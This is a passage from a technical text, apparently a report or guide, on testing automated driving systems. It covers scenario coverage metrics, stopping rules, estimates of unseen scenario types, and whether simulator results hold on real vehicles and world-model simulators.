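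More recent tools also check the model's output with fixed rules. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) has a language model write variations of a scenario in which driving software has already failed. The drafts can contain invalid coordinates, unsupported fields or vehicles in impossible places, so ordinary software completes and checks each one before it runs. It also checks that each variation keeps the conditions behind the original failure. For example, a variation on running a red light must still lead the ego past a traffic light. After the run, the tool marks the result as invalid if the simulation was unreliable or one of the assumptions did not hold.

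*TrafficAlign* (2026) compared scenarios with and without validation through a scenario language. The average collision rate of three driving models was 92.5% with validation and 87.3% without. This suggests that validation made the scenarios harder, but it doesn't show that more of them matched their descriptions, since an unavoidable crash also raises the collision rate.

Even the newest language models can't recover a speed that nobody wrote down, and some errors in the Scenic pipeline came from ambiguous arrows in police sketches. As a safeguard, a person can turn the crash report into a short abstract scenario without looking at the generated code, then run the monitor on the traces that the code produces. This catches mistakes such as a car cutting in from the wrong side or too late, even if the code runs without errors.

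## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

Engineers could generate valid cut-in scenarios indefinitely, because there is always another gap or speed to try. To decide what to test next and when to stop, they measure coverage, the share of a defined set of situations or value ranges that the tests have exercised. This percentage depends on how they define the set as well as on how much they test.

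### The `cover` directive

OpenSCENARIO DSL lets authors write coverage goals into the scenario code. ASAM's *Coverage* describes the directive for this, `cover`, which makes a tool record a value in every run. These lines add it to the abstract cut-in:

```
extend cut_in:
    event crossing is @enter.start

    cover(ego_speed, unit: kph, range: [90..130], every: 10,
        event: crossing)
    cover(real_gap, expression: ego.space_gap(cutter), unit: m,
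        range: [10..60], every: 10, ignore: real_gap > 60m,
        event: crossing)
    cover(slower_by, unit: kph, range: [10..40], every: 10,
        event: crossing)
    cover(from_side, event: crossing)
    cover(cells, items: [ego_speed, real_gap, slower_by, from_side],
        target: 5, event: crossing)
```

`event` sets when the tool takes the value. The default is the end of the scenario, which is too late to show how difficult the cut-in was, so the code defines an event for the start of `enter`, the moment of the crossing. For the gap, `expression` makes the tool measure the distance at that moment instead of using the value it requested before the run.

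`range` and `every` divide each range into buckets, here 10 km/h or 10 m wide. `items` crosses several values, creating one cell for each combination of their buckets. The values must all have the same sampling event. `target` sets how many samples a cell needs before it counts as covered.

`ignore` excludes values from the count, in this case those from runs where the ego slowed down so early that the gap exceeded 60 m. `illegal` marks values that indicate that the ego has malfunctioned. For instance, an item for the ego's actual speed could flag values above 130 km/h, because the motorway system should never drive faster than that.

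An engineer can raise the coverage percentage by ignoring cells that are hard to fill, so a reviewer should read the `ignore` conditions before the result. The `override` option also lets a project change the bucket widths or ignored values of a library scenario without editing the library. Two companies can therefore report coverage of the same scenario calculated over different sets of cells.

### How bucket width changes the result

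The directives above define 120 cells. The table shows what happens if an engineer halves the three bucket widths.

| Item | Range | Buckets | Buckets at half the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 90–130 km/h | 4 | 8 |
| Gap | 10–60 m | 5 | 10 |
| Speed difference | 10–40 km/h | 3 | 6 |
| Side | Left or right | 2 | 2 |
| **Cells** | | **120** | **960** |
| **Minimum number of runs** | | **600** | **4,800** |

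Each run falls into one cell, so getting five samples in each of 120 cells takes at least 600 runs. A tool reaches this minimum only if it aims every run at a cell that still needs samples. If it draws the values at random and all cells are equally likely, it needs about 1,500 runs for a 50% chance of getting five samples in every cell.

Suppose the team reaches 100% with exactly 600 runs and then halves the bucket widths. Those runs can put the required five samples in at most 120 of the 960 new cells, so coverage drops to 12.5% or less. If the team then does the missing runs and the ego passes them all, coverage returns to 100%, and the team has more evidence even though the car is no safer.

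The choice of dimensions matters as much as the bin widths. The logical cut-in from the earlier sections always comes from the right, so its runs can fill at most half of the cells. The earlier grid of 120 speed and gap combinations would fill 60 cells, because many combinations share a cell.

Wide buckets require fewer runs but can miss failures. In the cell with a gap of 10–20 m and a speed difference of 30–40 km/h, the time to collision ranges from 0.9 to 2.4 seconds, so all five samples could come from the easier end. The standard allows unequal buckets for such cases. With `buckets: [10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60]`, there are still five gap buckets and 120 cells, but three of the buckets lie below 20 m, where a small change in the gap matters most.

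The bucket edges also need to place each value in exactly one bucket. In one ASAM example, the first bucket is 10–19 km/h, which leaves 19.5 km/h without an obvious place. In another, the buckets share their boundaries, so a gap of exactly 20 m could count in either of two buckets. Engineers often choose round numbers, so this ambiguity can affect a large share of the runs.

Even full coverage of the ranges leaves out scenarios outside them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* points out that a logical scenario may not match the functional scenario behind it, so a team can find every critical case in the ranges and still miss others. For example, a car that cuts in 8 m ahead certainly "cuts in closely", but the table has no cell for it.

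### A percentage without a standard formula

ASAM describes a coverage grade as the number of observed buckets divided by the total. If a parameter has five possible values and the tests have used three, the grade is 60%. But ASAM also says the calculation is not part of the specification, so tool makers can choose their own.

Tools can report very different coverage for the same tests. If each of the 120 cells has four of its five required samples, a tool that counts only complete cells reports 0%, while one that gives partial credit reports 80%. Tools can also differ in whether they remove ignored cells from the total, and whether they average the separate items with the crossed cells, which are harder to fill. A coverage figure in a safety case therefore needs to be accompanied by the formula, the list of cells and the number of samples in each.

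### Coverage of the operating conditions

Buckets measure variation within one scenario. Whether a collection of scenarios covers the ODD is a separate question, and de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose a metric for it based on tags. They sort recorded scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and tag each one with relevant conditions. If N is the number of scenarios in a category that have a certain tag, and n is the number the team wants, then

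coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all pairs of tag and category / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

For example, suppose a team wants ten cut-ins by day and ten by night but has 500 by day and three by night. Its coverage is (10 + 3) / 20 = 65%, because daytime cut-ins beyond the first ten don't count.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the metric to HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. Their software found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, including 2,992 cut-ins. They used 18 tags for the types, positions, speeds and movements of surrounding vehicles. Every pair of tag and category occurred at least ten times, so the result was 100% for n = 10. It was lower for n = 100 because some pairs were rare. None of the tags described the weather, light or shape of the road, so the 100% result is not evidence that the recordings cover an ODD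 with night driving and rain.

Three further metrics measure how much of the recordings the scenarios cover, based on moments in time, nearby vehicles, and how long each nearby vehicle belongs to a scenario. About 75% of the moments belonged to at least one scenario. The rest had either no other vehicle or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100%.

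The vehicle metrics showed more serious gaps. Only one of the ten categories had a main role for a vehicle that could stay behind the ego throughout, so most traffic to the rear was not counted. A team relying on these categories could overlook a lorry close behind the ego during a cut-in.

De Gelder and colleagues warn that high coverage values can mislead. A category as broad as "driving on motorway" would cover every moment of a motorway recording without describing what happens in it, and software that wrongly detects scenarios also raises coverage. They leave suitable thresholds to future work.

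### Trees of scenario classes

Counting tags measures coverage of each condition separately. To measure coverage of combinations, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges the features of a scenario in a tree. A branch might divide roads into junctions, single-lane roads and multi-lane roads, with overtaking possible only under multi-lane roads. Each feature has a temporal logic formula that defines when a recording contains it. Some formulas need to hold only most of the time. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recording. Each permitted combination of features is a class, and coverage is the share of classes that occur in the data.

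They recorded 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA with up to 200 vehicles each. By treating every vehicle as the ego in turn, they obtained 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. Coverage depended heavily on how much of the tree they counted:

| Features counted | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| Roads and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
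| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

The first row reached 100% after 12,233 segments, about a tenth of the data. For roads, signs and other road users together, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of the segments and the other 160 observed classes for the rest. More of the same driving would therefore fill the remaining classes very slowly.

The full tree had 3,702 empty classes, too many to inspect, so Schallau and colleagues also listed pairs of features that never occurred together. Several involved overtaking, which appeared in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads, probably because CARLA's autopilot rarely overtakes. If so, a tester should change the simulated drivers instead of running the simulation for longer. Some empty classes may also be impossible in reality, since the tree rules out only the combinations that its author excluded. 100%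 coverage may therefore be impossible.

The same tree can hold traffic rules. *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) describes a toolchain in which a feature such as "must yield" can have a monitor that checks whether the ego vehicle yielded. A team can then see in which scenario classes a rule applied and in which of those the ego vehicle broke it.

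### Labelling recorded scenes automatically

Formulas like these need exact positions for all road users. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that recordings from real vehicles often lack them and that a person takes 10–15 minutes to label one scene. Their tool recognises 68 types of conflict between road users, taken from the classification used for the SHRP2 recordings.

The SCOUT study used 90,000 scenes of 5–15 seconds from vehicles of the company Nuro. A mostly automatic annotator designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. A model that processes both images and text was trained on 8,000 of these labels and then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. SCOUT, a much smaller model, was trained to reproduce the larger model's labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. It takes 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the larger model.

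SCOUT found 79% of the conflicts in 2,000 test scenes, and 82% of its reports were correct. Its F1 score was 0.80, against 0.84 for the larger model. That is good enough to search a large archive for examples, but the errors can distort coverage of rare types. Suppose a conflict occurs in one of 10,000 scenes and the software wrongly reports it in one of 1,000. A set of 90,000 scenes would then yield about nine real cases and 90 false ones, and the type would look well covered. A person should therefore check the examples of any type that has only a few.

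Yildiz and colleagues also mention methods that don't use fixed categories. One of them, GUARD, uses a statistical model to divide the parameter space into regions, so nobody has to choose a bucket width. However, the regions depend on the model's assumptions.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A type of scenario that is missing from the list doesn't lower any of these percentages. Statistics offers a partial remedy. Suppose a team records 2,000 scenarios in ordinary traffic and sorts them by type, and 40 of them turn out to be the only example of their type. The probability that the next scenario will be of a new type is then about

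40 / 2,000 = 2%.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953. If one of the 2,000 scenarios is removed at random, there is a 2% chance that the remaining 1,999 contain no other example of its type. The next scenario on the road is in almost the same position relative to the 2,000 already recorded, so its chance of being a new type is also about 2%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a machine learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably, even if they have occurred a few times.

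A related formula estimates how many new types a second sample of the same size would contain. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) traces it to the work of a naturalist named Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. The estimate for another two years alternately subtracts and adds these numbers (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …), which gives 75 new species. A test team can use the same calculation to judge whether another season of recording is worth its cost. The formula becomes unreliable when the second sample is much larger than the first.

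Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a rule for when to stop. They assume there is one more scenario type, which occurs with a given probability, and calculate how many samples a team would need to see every type, including that one. If the team already has more samples than that and hasn't seen a new type, it can stop. In one of their examples, with 45 known types, 46,561 samples were enough to find a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, with 99% confidence. For a type that makes up one in 100,000, the number was 512,982. When the missing type is much rarer than all the others, the required number is close to 4.6/p, where p is the type's probability, because the chance of missing it in n samples, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 1% at about n = 4.6/p.

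This rule considers one missing type at a time, so it can overlook the combined share of many rare types. Suppose there are 1,000 rare types, each making up one in 100,000 scenarios. A team with 50,000 samples could correctly rule out any single missing type with a share of one in 10,000. But about 607 of the rare types would still be missing, and together they would make up 0.6% of all scenarios. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing share would also be about 0.6%, because about 303 of the rare types would have occurred exactly once in the 50,000 samples. A team should therefore calculate both.

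Both methods assume that the samples are independent and come from the traffic in which the system will drive. Hauer and colleagues note that recordings from flat country are unlikely to include mountain scenarios. Scenarios from a search tool or a hand-written list are unsuitable because their frequencies reflect the choices of the people who produced them. The results also depend on how finely the team divides scenarios into types. If it sorts the same 2,000 recordings into five broad types, no type will have exactly one example, and the estimate will fall to zero.

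The missing types may still be dangerous even if the estimate is small. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if hazards are spread over very many rare events, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company can afford.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Coverage would be a good guide to testing if raising it exposed more faults. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tested this in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*. Their simulated car had to find a target in a small road network without hitting parked or moving cars. They described each map by three distances, such as from the car's start to the target, and divided each into six levels, giving 216 cells.

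The researchers built seven faults into the car's software, such as a halved range for detecting road markings. One test generator produced 20,000 random maps in each trial and simulated only those that filled a new cell. The other had the same computing time but simulated every map it produced. Both generators ran each map they simulated once with each fault, and the researchers repeated the comparison five times.

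| Average result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |

Coverage more than doubled, but both methods found every fault. In a further series with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault. The guided method had its clearest advantage, 16 percentage points, on two faults that occur only during overtaking. Its maps had longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake.

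The experiment was an easy test for both methods. Hawkins and Alexander had chosen faults that were easy to trigger, because the software was so immature that about a third of the runs ended in an accident even without a seeded fault. Random testing was therefore almost certain to find every fault. They expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults appear only in unusual combinations of circumstances. This is plausible, but their data don't show it. Their three distances were also only loosely related to the faults, and a coverage measure can help only if its dimensions affect whether the system fails.

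Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, examined a different problem, which is that some apparent failures come from the simulator. They collected 1,219 events from simulated traffic. Only 230 were genuine failures of the driving system, while 690 were artefacts, a category that includes cases such as an emergency stop where a road in the map ends by mistake. They then compared ways to select 100 events from the collection:

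| Basis of selection | Coverage | Genuine failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Coverage, risk, realism and validity (WM-Cov) | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting by coverage alone was hardly better than chance, and most of the events it added were worthless as evidence. Selecting by risk alone found only genuine failures but missed most of the possible situations. The combined method looks best, but the comparison favours it because it could use existing scores for every event's realism and artefact risk, which a tester doesn't have before running the simulations. In a second collection, where many of the riskiest events were artefacts, selecting by risk alone picked 25 artefacts or invalid events.

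Counting failures without regard to coverage can greatly overstate the variety of a team's tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle drives.

### How teams decide to stop

Cui and colleagues' rule allows a team to stop testing when coverage has barely grown and hardly any new kinds of failure have appeared over a recent series of runs. The uncertainty about the failure rate must also be small enough, the share of artefacts must be low, and no required cell may be empty. In a trial on the second collection, a simpler version of this rule stopped after 66 runs, whereas selection by coverage alone continued to 109.

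The tester still has to choose the length of the series and the thresholds, and a short series can end a campaign too early. In the earlier cyclist scenario, a rule based only on the last 50 runs could have stopped the campaign while the solver was still producing variations of its first large group.

Companies use both numbers and judgement to decide when to stop testing. In *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies, mostly large vehicle manufacturers, in six countries. Some said they use coverage and performance figures to decide whether to continue. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the figures are inconclusive, and two said time and resources also limit how much they test. Some look for saturation in road data, meaning the vehicle has driven far enough and still behaves as expected. One company releases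 its system in stages, each with a mileage target.

None of the nine participants interviewed by Song and colleagues reported an established method for determining when scenario coverage is sufficient. They had ways to add scenarios, for example from road data or with AI tools, but no agreed point at which to stop. The sample is small, and seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, so other companies may have methods that these interviews missed. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and did not inspect test records.

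One interviewee stressed judging results against requirements that the company had set before the campaign. This is especially useful for coverage, because if a team fixes its buckets, targets and ignored values before the first run, nobody can widen a bucket afterwards to turn 85% into 100%. The team may still need to change the cells when it learns something new, such as that the ego fails only below 12 m, but it can then report the result under both the old and new definitions.

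## Checking whether simulated results hold on real vehicles

Most scenario runs take place in a simulator, so a filled coverage cell is evidence about the road only if a real car would have produced the same result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can put a dangerous car on the road. It creates false alarms when the system fails only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time. To measure how often each occurs, a team has to run the same scenarios in simulation and on a real vehicle.

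### Where simulators go wrong

| Source of error | Example in a simulated cut-in |
|---|---|
| Sensor images | The simulator draws the other car without spray or glare, so the ego detects it earlier than it would on a wet road. |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated ego brakes harder than a real one with worn tyres. |
| Other road users | The simulated driver always completes the lane change, while a real one might notice the ego and pull back. |
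| Timing | The simulator waits until the driving software has finished each calculation. Real traffic keeps moving. |
| Variation between runs | The same scenario file ends in a collision once and without one the next time. |

Small simulation errors matter most in tests that the ego barely passes, so a simulator that is right about most cells can still be wrong about the few that decide whether the system is safe. Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead, 40 km/h slower than the ego, and holds its speed. In the simulator, the ego starts to brake after 0.5 seconds, at 8 m/s², and stays 1.7 m clear. If the real car's computer takes 0.2 seconds longer, the ego hits the other car at a speed difference of 10 km/h. If the computer is on time but the road only allows braking at 6 m/s², the ego hits it at a difference of 11 km/h. In the concrete cut-in, with a gap of 30 m and a difference of 25 km/h, the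 ego would stay 21 m clear even with both errors together.

### From a Scenic program to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a formal scenario in simulation and then on a real car. They used Scenic to describe a right turn at a junction where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The delay before the pedestrian set off varied from 7 to 15 seconds, the distance walked before the pause from 4 to 7 m, and the length of the pause from 1 to 3 seconds. A formula in metric temporal logic required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. Since the front bumper was 2.1 m from the car's centre, this left about 40 cm in front of the car.

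The researchers ran 1,294 concrete cases in LGSVL, a simulator from LG Electronics, with Apollo driving a virtual car through a digital copy of a Californian test site. About 2% of the cases broke the rule. They chose seven cases to repeat at the real site, using a Lincoln saloon with the same driving software and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day.

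| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **23** | **6** |

The track result matched the simulation in 5 of 8 runs of cases simulated as unsafe (62.5%) and in 14 of 15 runs of cases simulated as safe (93.3%). The simulator was useful for choosing track tests, because seven cases picked at random would probably all have been harmless. But with so few runs, the true rates could be anywhere from 24% to 91% for unsafe results and from 68% to nearly 100% for safe ones. Even these ranges are too narrow, since they treat repeated runs of the same case as independent. Fremont and colleagues also left out one group of simulated failures because the track equipment could not easily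 reproduce them.

Despite the 93.3% figure, many real failures could go unnoticed because simulated passes far outnumber simulated failures. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 simulated failures are real, that makes 16 real failures. If just 1% of the other 1,268 cases would fail on the track, that makes another 13.

A wide margin in one simulation also did not reliably predict a wide margin on the track. In one case the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation, about as far as in the clearly safe cases, but came within 1.94 m in one track run. The researchers had classed this case as marginal only because similar parameter values led to failures. In another case, the minimum distance was 4.8 m in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m across five track runs.

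Some of this spread arose because the track equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so a person started it by hand after a countdown. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in space or time, counting 1 m or 1 second as 1. The average was 5–11 between track and simulation, but only 1–4 among the repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model the effect of a slight slope. Other possible causes were sparser lidar data in the simulator and a different computer.

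The recordings also showed why the car failed. Before the collision, Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding and driving on, and in the fifth it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Such switching depends less on realistic images than detection does, which may be why simulation could reveal these cases.

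### Image faults on a model car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a 1:16 scale model car, which made hundreds of comparisons between simulation and reality practical. The car drove around an 11 m track at up to 5 km/h, and one of three neural networks steered it from camera images. The researchers disturbed the images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each. They also tried adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the image calculated to mislead the network. They ran each setting for one lap in the simulator and one on the track, for a total of 642 laps.

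| Disturbance | Pairs | Equally severe result | Worse on the real car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image faults | 285 | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

The simulator understated the effect of ordinary faults and overstated the effect of adversarial patterns, so no single safety margin would correct both. The real car failed in 25 of the 86 settings that the virtual car passed. Repeating on the real car only the half of those 86 settings with the highest network uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

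Stocco and colleagues also found that the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, although the cars' paths differed. A team that compared only the software's output would have wrongly concluded that the simulator matched reality. Friction, battery voltage and delays in the steering mechanism affect how a car moves after the software issues a command.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about road vehicles. A toy car on an empty track has little in common with a car in motorway traffic. The researchers also trained separate networks for the simulator and the real car, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the simulator.

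### Runs that differ when repeated

Comparing two software versions in a simulator only works if repeating the same test gives the same result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) checked this in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* for five combinations of driving software and simulator, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the combination and the pass criterion, between 1% and 74% of the tests switched between pass and fail when repeated. In one test, the ego vehicle avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in the next. In another, a car that had previously driven normally suddenly left the road and crashed into a building.

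Tests of lane keeping alone were the most stable. Transfuser, which uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands, gave much less stable results than Pylot, which divides the task among separate modules. This difference matters more now that several developers use end-to-end systems like Transfuser.

When Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. A single run can miss a failure that happens only some of the time. If the ego vehicle fails a scenario in 20% of runs, one run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and the team needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating every test 14 times takes a lot of simulation time, so the researchers also trained software to recognise unstable tests from a single run. Its F1 scores were between 82% and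 96% in three of the set-ups.

Common simulators still give varying results, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel as causes. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes searching for failures that occur in more than one simulator. This should remove many false alarms, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality. For example, two simulators with the same idealised tyre model will make the same mistake.

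Real runs also vary, from 3.4 to 14.4 m on the Californian track, and a perfectly repeatable simulator that always returns 4.8 m would not reproduce that range. Exact repetition is best for debugging, but for a safety verdict the team should deliberately vary delays, friction and sensor noise within limits it has measured on the real car.

### Newer systems and newer comparisons

The percentages from these three studies are now mostly of historical interest. Development of LGSVL ended in 2022, according to *SimADFuzz* (2024), while CARLA has continued to improve. The Apollo version used on the Californian track dated from January 2019. Simulators can now rebuild a recorded street from camera and lidar data, which reduces the difference between simulated and real images, and learned traffic models can make other drivers react more naturally. End-to-end driving systems have made the images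 more important, because these systems have no separate list of detected objects that a simulator could supply instead.

More recently, *Sim2Val* (2025) compared road tests of an end-to-end driving system with simulations of selected events from them, such as junctions, bends and stops. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the system drive for eight seconds. The car's average distance from the lane centre and its final distance to the nearest road user correlated highly with the values from the real drive. Such a correlation lets a team combine a few road tests with many simulated ones to estimate a measure's average on real roads more precisely.

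However, correlation is weaker than agreement. A simulator that makes every gap 2 m too long correlates perfectly with reality but still reports a pass in some cases where the real vehicle would collide. A simulation that starts from a real recording also has only eight seconds to diverge from it, and ordinary junctions and bends produce few failures.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) covers the opposite extreme, a learned controller for manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. The researchers used simulation to find conditions in which a real attempt would be reasonably safe, drove the real vehicle under those conditions at about 6 m/s, and compared the measurements with 98 simulated runs. The real car rotated as the simulated one had, but the comparison exposed a defect that neither set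 of data had revealed alone. The case is too narrow to support conclusions about motorway driving, but using simulation first to find safer test conditions would also suit dangerous cut-ins.

There is still little direct evidence on whether pass/fail verdicts from simulation hold on real vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies published since 2018 on the gap between simulation and reality. Although 132 of them matched simulated with real data in some way, only 26 reported collision rates and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Many of the others compared images or detections, and better images may not change what the car does. They recommend paired simulated and real tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing. Their review covers only peer-reviewed work, so manufacturers may have better unpublished data.

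### Validating a simulator for one use

Nobody can show that a simulator is realistic in general, but a team can show that it is good enough for a particular decision. Suppose the team wants to use simulation to decide whether the ego avoids a collision in the logical cut-in, by day and on a dry road. A sound validation would go roughly like this:

1. **State the decision.** A simulator that raises many false alarms can still serve to search for faults, because engineers can recheck each one. For a pass/fail decision, false confidence is the main concern.
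2. **Set the tolerances.** The team decides before any comparison which quantities have to match and how closely, for example the smallest gap to within 1 m.
3. **Choose the pairs.** The cases should span the speeds and gaps of the scenario, with extra cases where the ego only just passes. Each needs several runs in both settings.
4. **Keep some track data back.** If engineers adjust the simulated tyres until they match ten track runs, those ten runs can no longer test the simulator.
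5. **Report both kinds of disagreement**, together with the conditions that the comparison covered. Night and rain need their own pairs, and a new sensor or a major simulator update calls for new ones.

The purpose of a test also determines what has to be realistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on simulated rain, explains that in a test of driving behaviour the car must respond as it would in reality, while in a test of perception, recognition must get worse as it would in real rain. For a perception test, simulated rain can therefore look artificial to a person, provided the camera loses the lane markings at the same rainfall as on the road.

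The number of pairs limits how strong the conclusion can be. If 30 randomly chosen simulated passes are all passes on the track too, the rate of false passes could still be as high as 9.5%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the team needs about 300 pairs with no false passes. At the pace of the Californian experiment, that is six full days of driving, plus the time to set up each scenario. A team could do this for one family of cut-ins but hardly for hundreds, so teams have to decide which simulated results matter most to the safety case.

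### The UN credibility criteria

The UN rules accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. The UN's guidelines on its New Assessment/Test Method for automated driving (NATM), which preceded Regulation No. 185, explain credibility through five properties:

| Property | Question for the manufacturer | Example for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation tools do, and what are the risks of relying on them? | They model dry roads but not spray. |
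| Accuracy | How well do they reproduce real data? | Simulated and measured braking distances differ by less than a stated limit. |
| Correctness | Are the data and algorithms sound? | Halving the time step does not change the result. |
| Usability | What training and experience do the users need? | Only trained staff can change the tyre model. |
| Fitness for purpose | Do the tools suit this driving system and its ODD? | The comparison with real runs extends to 130 km/h. |

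The manufacturer must also document software versions and where the data came from, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The guidelines set no general accuracy limit, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies its own, as in the rest of the UN approach. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar framework. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, also covers simulation credibility.

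*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five existing approaches to credibility because they rely largely on what developers report about their own models, with few ways to check it. These approaches also assess models one at a time. A radar model and a tyre model can each be accurate while the complete simulation is not, for instance because the radar data reach the driving software too late. Validating the whole chain requires measurements from the whole vehicle, which a supplier may not have and a manufacturer may not want to share. An authority can partly compensate in its confirmatory tests by choosing for itself which tests passed in simulation should be repeated on a track.

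### Simulators built on generative models

A conventional simulator calculates motion from equations that engineers can inspect. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It generates the next camera images from the current ones and the ego's steering and braking, so a driving system can be run in the generated video. Engineers can create unusual traffic this way without modelling every object by hand, but they can't inspect an equation for how quickly a gap between vehicles closes.

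In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of proof for such simulators. Each level requires the ones before it, and simulated verdicts count as evidence of safety only at level 4.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The images are coherent and stable. |
| 1 | Different actions by the ego lead to correspondingly different outcomes. |
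| 2 | The reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the software refuses requests outside them. |
| 3 | Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving system. |
| 4 | Results in simulation predict measured results in reality. |

They applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that produced better images followed the ego vehicle's actions less well, so image quality is no reason to trust a test verdict. Part of the problem is the training data, because human drivers seldom brake as hard as they can or swerve at 110 km/h. Tests of close cut-ins focus on emergency stops, and a model trained on few of them has little basis for predicting what follows one.

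Oefinger and colleagues have not yet shown that the levels they propose are sufficient or in the right order, and no general method yet exists for recognising requests outside the valid conditions. Their proposal also excludes simulators that reconstruct a recorded street, since engineers can compare those with the original recording.

Cui and colleagues address the same problem by checking the test records. Before WM-Cov counts a generated run towards coverage, it checks whether the requested situation occurred and whether the result is plausible. If a tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets cars in daylight, the run doesn't count. Failures that the simulator itself caused, called artefacts, don't count either. The team counts repeats of the same failure once when it measures how varied the failures are.

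They tried this with DriveArena, a simulator that combines a traffic model with generated camera images. Two driving systems, UniAD and VAD, each drove under six conditions, including an aggressive cut-in. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. Of the 5-second runs, 174 of 180 were complete, compared with 130 of 180 for the 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 longer runs, UniAD never responded, which could be miscounted as 15 runs without a collision.

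What counts as valid is itself uncertain. When Cui and colleagues audited 141 of their labels, the audit labels matched the originals in only 41% of cases, mainly because of differences in separating new failures from duplicates. Counts of distinct failures will therefore depend on who does the labelling. The audit did confirm the labels for artefacts, and identifying artefacts matters more for safety than identifying duplicates. WM-Cov also makes no comparison with real vehicles. It can remove obviously worthless runs, but the remaining runs still need the paired results required at level 4.

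## Estimating the risk that remains after testing

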